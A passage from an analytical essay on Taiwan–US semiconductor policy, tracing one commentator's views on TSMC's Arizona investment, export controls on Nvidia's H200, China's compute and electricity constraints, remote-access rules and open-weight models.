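| July 2026 | $265 billion | 10 fabs, 2 packaging plants, a research centre |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the latest total, and the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) gives the breakdown. On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab, TSMC's chairman C.C. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump announced a new total of $365 billion. TSMC then said Wei had meant the July pledge and the total was still $265 billion.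 The White House stood by $365 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). Only one of the ten fabs is in production, so these totals consist mostly of promised investment.

The US government has asked Taiwan for a split in chip production as well as money. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told NewsNation that he wanted the United States to make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan to make the other half. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had never agreed to a 50-50 split and would not.

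The next figure was 40 per cent, but accounts differ on what it referred to. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a goal of meeting 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic plants by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. The demand that Taipei called "impossible" in February 2026 was to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity. If Taiwan makes 100 advanced chips and Americans buy 70 of them, meeting 40 per cent of American demand takes 28 chips from American plants, while moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity means moving the production of 40. New plants could also meet the demand target without Taiwan giving up any production lines.

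Either would be difficult by 2029. TSMC will have at most three Arizona fabs running by then if the third takes about as long as the second to go from receiving its machines to starting production. A second article from the Stimson Center supports onshoring but calls the 40 per cent demand counterproductive because it unsettles people in Taiwan and helps politicians who distrust the United States. The Center thinks America would need decades to develop advantages like Taiwan's.

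Hsu and Hsieh had asked for a free-trade agreement instead of political gestures such as Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei. Taiwan got a trade agreement in January 2026, but it promotes the onshoring they had warned against. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taipei promised $250 billion in credit to support them.

Taipei's other defence is to keep the newest technology in Taiwan, as Hsu recommends. The cabinet repeated its promise to do so after the July pledge, according to a headline carried with Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026). But TSMC now intends to make chips in Arizona with A14, the process due after its 2-nanometre generation. The government can still keep that promise if Taiwan gets each process first, but it would then be protecting a lead of a few years rather than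 a monopoly.

### Why Hsu's position moved

Some of the April 2023 article probably reflects Hsieh's views. In 2024, writing without Hsu, Hsieh still argued that American subsidies could distract TSMC from innovation and cause it to lose its lead. Hsu did not make this argument at Brookings or in the memo. But in December 2022, writing alone, Hsu had warned against moving too much production abroad, so his caution did not come from Hsieh.

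Hsu had already rejected the hollowing-out charge in September 2023, so Trump's tariffs and the $100 billion pledge came too late to explain his change of position. The trouble in Arizona that summer is a better explanation. In April he could still ask whether onshoring was wise, but by September TSMC was committed to a $40 billion project that was going badly. Its failure would have cost the company money and embarrassed both governments, so even someone who had opposed the project could want it to succeed.

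In 2025, President Lai called the Arizona investment the "best model" for building supply chains without China (Bodeen, 2025), and Wei attributed it to customer demand (Fortune, 2025). Leading figures in the Kuomintang, Hsu's old party, attacked the deal, and former president Ma Ying-jeou accused Lai of "selling" TSMC. Hsu didn't join them, and told NPR that Taipei saw the money as "an insurance policy for security" (Michigan Public).

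In the same interview, Hsu said that the most advanced generations of chips should stay in Taiwan, which is the best evidence for how to interpret the memo's omission of the silicon shield. He published the memo only weeks later, for Congress and the Trump administration, after a discussion with companies that had an interest in American incentives. It is much more likely that he left the shield out to suit those readers than that he had stopped believing in it. The omission still matters, because American officials reading the memo would not learn that its author wants the newest chips made in Taiwan.

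Hsu seems to have changed his mind about whether onshoring damages TSMC. In April 2023 he thought the cost of onshoring threatened the company's long-term competitiveness. In September he still believed that American chips would cost far more, and gave an alarming figure, but he no longer drew the same conclusion and didn't explain why. TSMC's results since then support his later view, largely because the extra cost turned out to be much smaller than he had said.

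## Export controls and the contest over AI computing power

At the Brookings Institution panel in September 2023, an audience member asked whether America's allies would keep following its export controls. Hsu replied that the controls were "effective as we speak today" but would have repercussions if Washington ignored what they cost companies. He said Taiwan would comply because national security came before business for the moment. He wanted to know whether more rounds of controls were coming and how the United States would help companies with their losses.

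He also said that smugglers were still bringing advanced chips into China through Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Three years later, on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang had never acknowledged the smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

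In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Hsu's Hudson colleague David Feith (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is the H200's predecessor, equally fast at calculation but with less memory. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Hsu was right about the smuggling, but smuggling on this scale also suggests that Chinese buyers badly want American chips.

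On the same panel, Hsu mistakenly said that Huawei's newly released Mate 60 Pro phone had a 5-nanometre processor. It had a 7-nanometre chip, and 7 nanometres is roughly the limit for the older lithography machines that China has, as Chris Meserole explained a few minutes later. A 5-nanometre chip would have suggested that China had found a way around its lack of EUV, but Hsu said that Huawei was stuck without EUV and had released the phone mainly as a political gesture.

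### The argument of the H200 op-ed

By March 2026 Hsu doubted that denying China particular chips could achieve much for long. In his Washington Times article *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, he called the decision to allow H200 sales "a sensible judgment". He argued that the competition had changed, but didn't claim that export controls had failed or that China had overtaken the United States.

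He distinguishes training an AI model from deploying it in factories, logistics networks, government agencies and military units, and argues that AI begins to reshape economies and power when it is deployed. A trained model can run on weaker chips if there are enough of them, and Chinese companies increasingly design chips for this purpose. He thinks China's main constraints are now electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and the organisational ability to fit AI into real work, and that a better processor would do little to fix them. He therefore describes denying China the H200 as "more like a speed bump than a roadblock".

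The distinction between training and deployment is sound up to a point. In training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, and slow ones hold up the rest. A deployed model answers many separate requests, which an operator can spread over modest machines. But a chip must reread much of the model from memory to produce each new word, so deployment benefits from fast memory, one of the H200's strengths. Feith makes the same point about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Much of modern training also consists of having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, which requires hardware close to what deployment requires, so a country with enough chips for one can do much of the other.

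### Chips, factories and electricity

Hsu's argument needs weaker chips to be available "in large quantities", and he gives no figures. The relation he relies on is simple enough to write down:

usable compute = performance per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (electricity available ÷ electricity per chip)

Feith cites 2026 estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They are given in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 processor to account for differences in performance. American production is about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, which is 43 to 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000, though TSMC makes most of the American chips in Taiwan.

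The electricity figures below rest on rough assumptions. A B300 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, or perhaps 2 including its share of the server and cooling. If Chinese chips need three times as much power for the same work, they would draw 6 kilowatts.

| Chinese production | B300-equivalents | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei in 2026, low estimate | 62,000 | 0.4 gigawatts |
| Huawei in 2026, high estimate | 160,000 | 1 gigawatt |
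| Enough to match American production | 6,890,000 | 41 gigawatts |

China uses more than 1,100 gigawatts of electricity on average. Even the demand in the last row is less than 4 per cent of that, and the chips Huawei actually produces use less than 0.1 per cent. Connecting a particular data centre to the grid can still take years, but the country as a whole is short of chips rather than electricity, so Hsu has the order of the constraints wrong.

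Hsu has also described electricity as an advantage for China, although it is a constraint in the op-ed. In *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, a Taiwan Frontlines podcast episode with Taiwan AI Labs founder Ethan Tu, he said that China could train its models on "good enough" chips, in larger numbers and with "more sufficient power", and get the same performance as the United States. Feith agrees about electricity, crediting China with "enormous energy resources". Hsu's remark also extends his argument from deployment to training, where the shortage of chips hurts most.

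Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, did a similar calculation from company roadmaps in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. He accepts Hsu's point that engineers can pool weaker chips, and in government he and his colleagues assumed that pooling involved no loss. But he argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to pool. He expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million of them, Huawei would need about 200 million to keep up. Press reports put Huawei's planned output for 2026 at 600,000. On fairly generous assumptions about yield, making 200 million chips would take 11 million wafers a year, about two-thirds of TSMC's output.

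Forecasts like these can be wrong. Feith thinks the performance gap could reach 17 times by 2027, which would reduce the number to roughly 130 million, still far more than Huawei could make. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint, which contradicts Hsu's account.

### How much computing power is enough

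Hsu could reply that McGuire is answering the wrong question, because China only needs enough chips to put AI into its factories and ministries, and that doesn't require matching Nvidia's output.

A rough calculation can test this reply. It uses the low estimate for Huawei and counts each B300 as four H200s, which is about right under the TPP measure in the American rules. It also assumes that the chips run at a tenth of their theoretical speed, on a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, and two operations per parameter. The chips would then produce about 53 trillion tokens a day, or nearly 40,000 for every person in China. That is plenty for chatbots, translation and paperwork, and Huawei would add at least as much again each year.

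AI agents need far more computing power. If an agent working on long software tasks uses 20 million tokens a day, the same chips could run fewer than 3 million agents, in a country with more than 700 million workers. Hsu's reply therefore works for light uses of AI and for military uses that need few chips. It is much weaker if the economic gains come from running agents in very large numbers, as American companies are now trying to do.

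Tu said on the podcast that a Chinese company can train a language model on computers it rents abroad, but every drone and self-driving vehicle needs its own chip. He therefore thought controls could slow China's production of these machines, though he expected the controls to be bad for the United States in the long run. Using AI in these machines is also a form of deployment, one where the number of chips matters even more.

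Feith also disputes that controls drive China to make its own chips. He argues that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, so selling it chips now would help its AI companies without making Beijing give up on self-reliance. But controls could still speed up the effort, because losing access to Nvidia gives Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and their orders help Huawei improve.

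### What happened to the H200

Hsu wrote that Beijing had shown little enthusiasm for the H200. He said this was because Chinese companies had learned that Washington could withdraw access abruptly and didn't want to build long-term systems on American hardware. Feith suggests other explanations. Some officials may want to force Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, and others may be holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell processors or already getting them by other routes.

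Later events support Hsu's account of the government more than his account of the companies. AsiaOne reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, despite Beijing's import restrictions. In August Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Sales then picked up, but Nvidia's unexplained halt to shipments is the kind of interruption Hsu said Chinese companies feared.

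James reported in August that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, though most had to stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would total a million H200s, or about 250,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than the high estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. If Chinese companies had received and used them all, the H200 would have more than doubled China's new supply for the year. But so few arrived that it is impossible to tell from 2026 how much being denied the chips would have hurt China.

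Electricity did become a problem in Hong Kong, which can't power the chips that have to stay there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips would need at least 600 megawatts, more than a tenth of the city's average electricity use. This fits Hsu's warning about infrastructure, but the difficulty comes from the restrictions that keep the chips in Hong Kong, since the mainland has far more power.

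### Controlling clusters instead of chips

Hsu would keep export controls but concentrate them on advanced training systems, on computing clusters large enough to operate "at a national scale", and on military, surveillance and intelligence uses.

But a cluster consists of chips, and Washington loses most of its control once a Chinese company owns them. The Commerce Department could not stop a company with 100,000 H200s in mainland China from wiring them together, or see whether it was training a model or serving customers. Military uses are even harder to police because they may need few chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the armed forces had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted chips. Michael Sobolik, another Hudson colleague, argues in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* for denying China the chips altogether. He says the controls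 don't seem to be doing Nvidia material harm, and cites Huang's boast in February 2026 that demand for computing was growing exponentially. If Sobolik is right, Hsu's question in 2023 about compensating companies has become much less pressing, at least for Nvidia.

Cluster controls are more practical outside China, where data centres still need American permission to buy chips. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The November rule on remote access targets this practice, and its threshold for combined computing power is close to what Hsu had asked for in March. It also requires data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers" (Johnson,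 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

But the rule supplements the limits on selling chips and would make little sense without them, because a Chinese company that could freely import chips wouldn't have to rent them in Malaysia. American policy is already inconsistent, since one company's allowance of 100,000 H200s is about 130 times the rule's threshold.

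Hsu's approach could work better if chips reported their location or if sellers could limit how many chips a customer connected. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would require technical measures against diversion, though these would reveal a chip's location more easily than its use.

His list also leaves out chipmaking equipment, which Feith thinks may be the most important export-control issue. The omission is odd because Hsu expects the H200 to matter less as China's "domestic alternatives improve", and how quickly they improve depends heavily on the machines Chinese fabs can buy. Feith says China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and American companies' offshore operations. Hsu does discuss chipmaking equipment in *Tools of Leverage*.

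### Models that anyone can download

Hsu makes a stronger case when he says that hardware is no longer the only source of leverage. Chinese companies release capable open-weight models that American developers can download and build on, and he argues that this creates dependencies "that chip controls cannot address". He wants clear standards for evaluating and using foreign models in sensitive settings. In 2023, Meserole worried about the reverse, that China could simply download advanced models that Americans had released.

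Depending on a downloaded model is different from depending on a chip supplier because the user keeps a working copy. Beijing can't switch that copy off, and data can stay on the user's computers. The risks are hidden faults or biases in the model and reliance on its makers for the next version. If Beijing restricted exports of its frontier models, American developers would lose access to new versions but keep the old ones. The models would spread less widely, weakening Hsu's claim that China gains influence by distributing them. But the restrictions would also show that he was right about the risk of relying on them. His proposed standards would still be useful for the copies already in circulation.

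Feith describes another way around the hardware limits, called distillation, in which Chinese labs query American models in bulk and train their own models on the answers. They still need chips to do this, but they get some of the benefit of American computing power without importing any. This supports Hsu's view that a strategy based only on chips is too narrow, though Feith wants tighter chip controls.

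The op-ed does not propose that democracies share computing power. Hsu came closest on the Brookings panel, where he said he hoped allies would build a more cohesive semiconductor supply chain. That would involve making chips together, but it leaves open who gets to use them.

Hsu advised restraint in both December 2022 and 2026, but for nearly opposite reasons. In 2022 he feared that denying China advanced chips would work too well and leave it with nothing to lose by attacking Taiwan. In 2026 he doubts that denial works for long. Either outcome could leave China with less to lose by attacking. Hsu doesn't mention Taiwan in the op-ed, although selling the H200 to Chinese companies would restore some of the dependence on TSMC that he once wanted to preserve.
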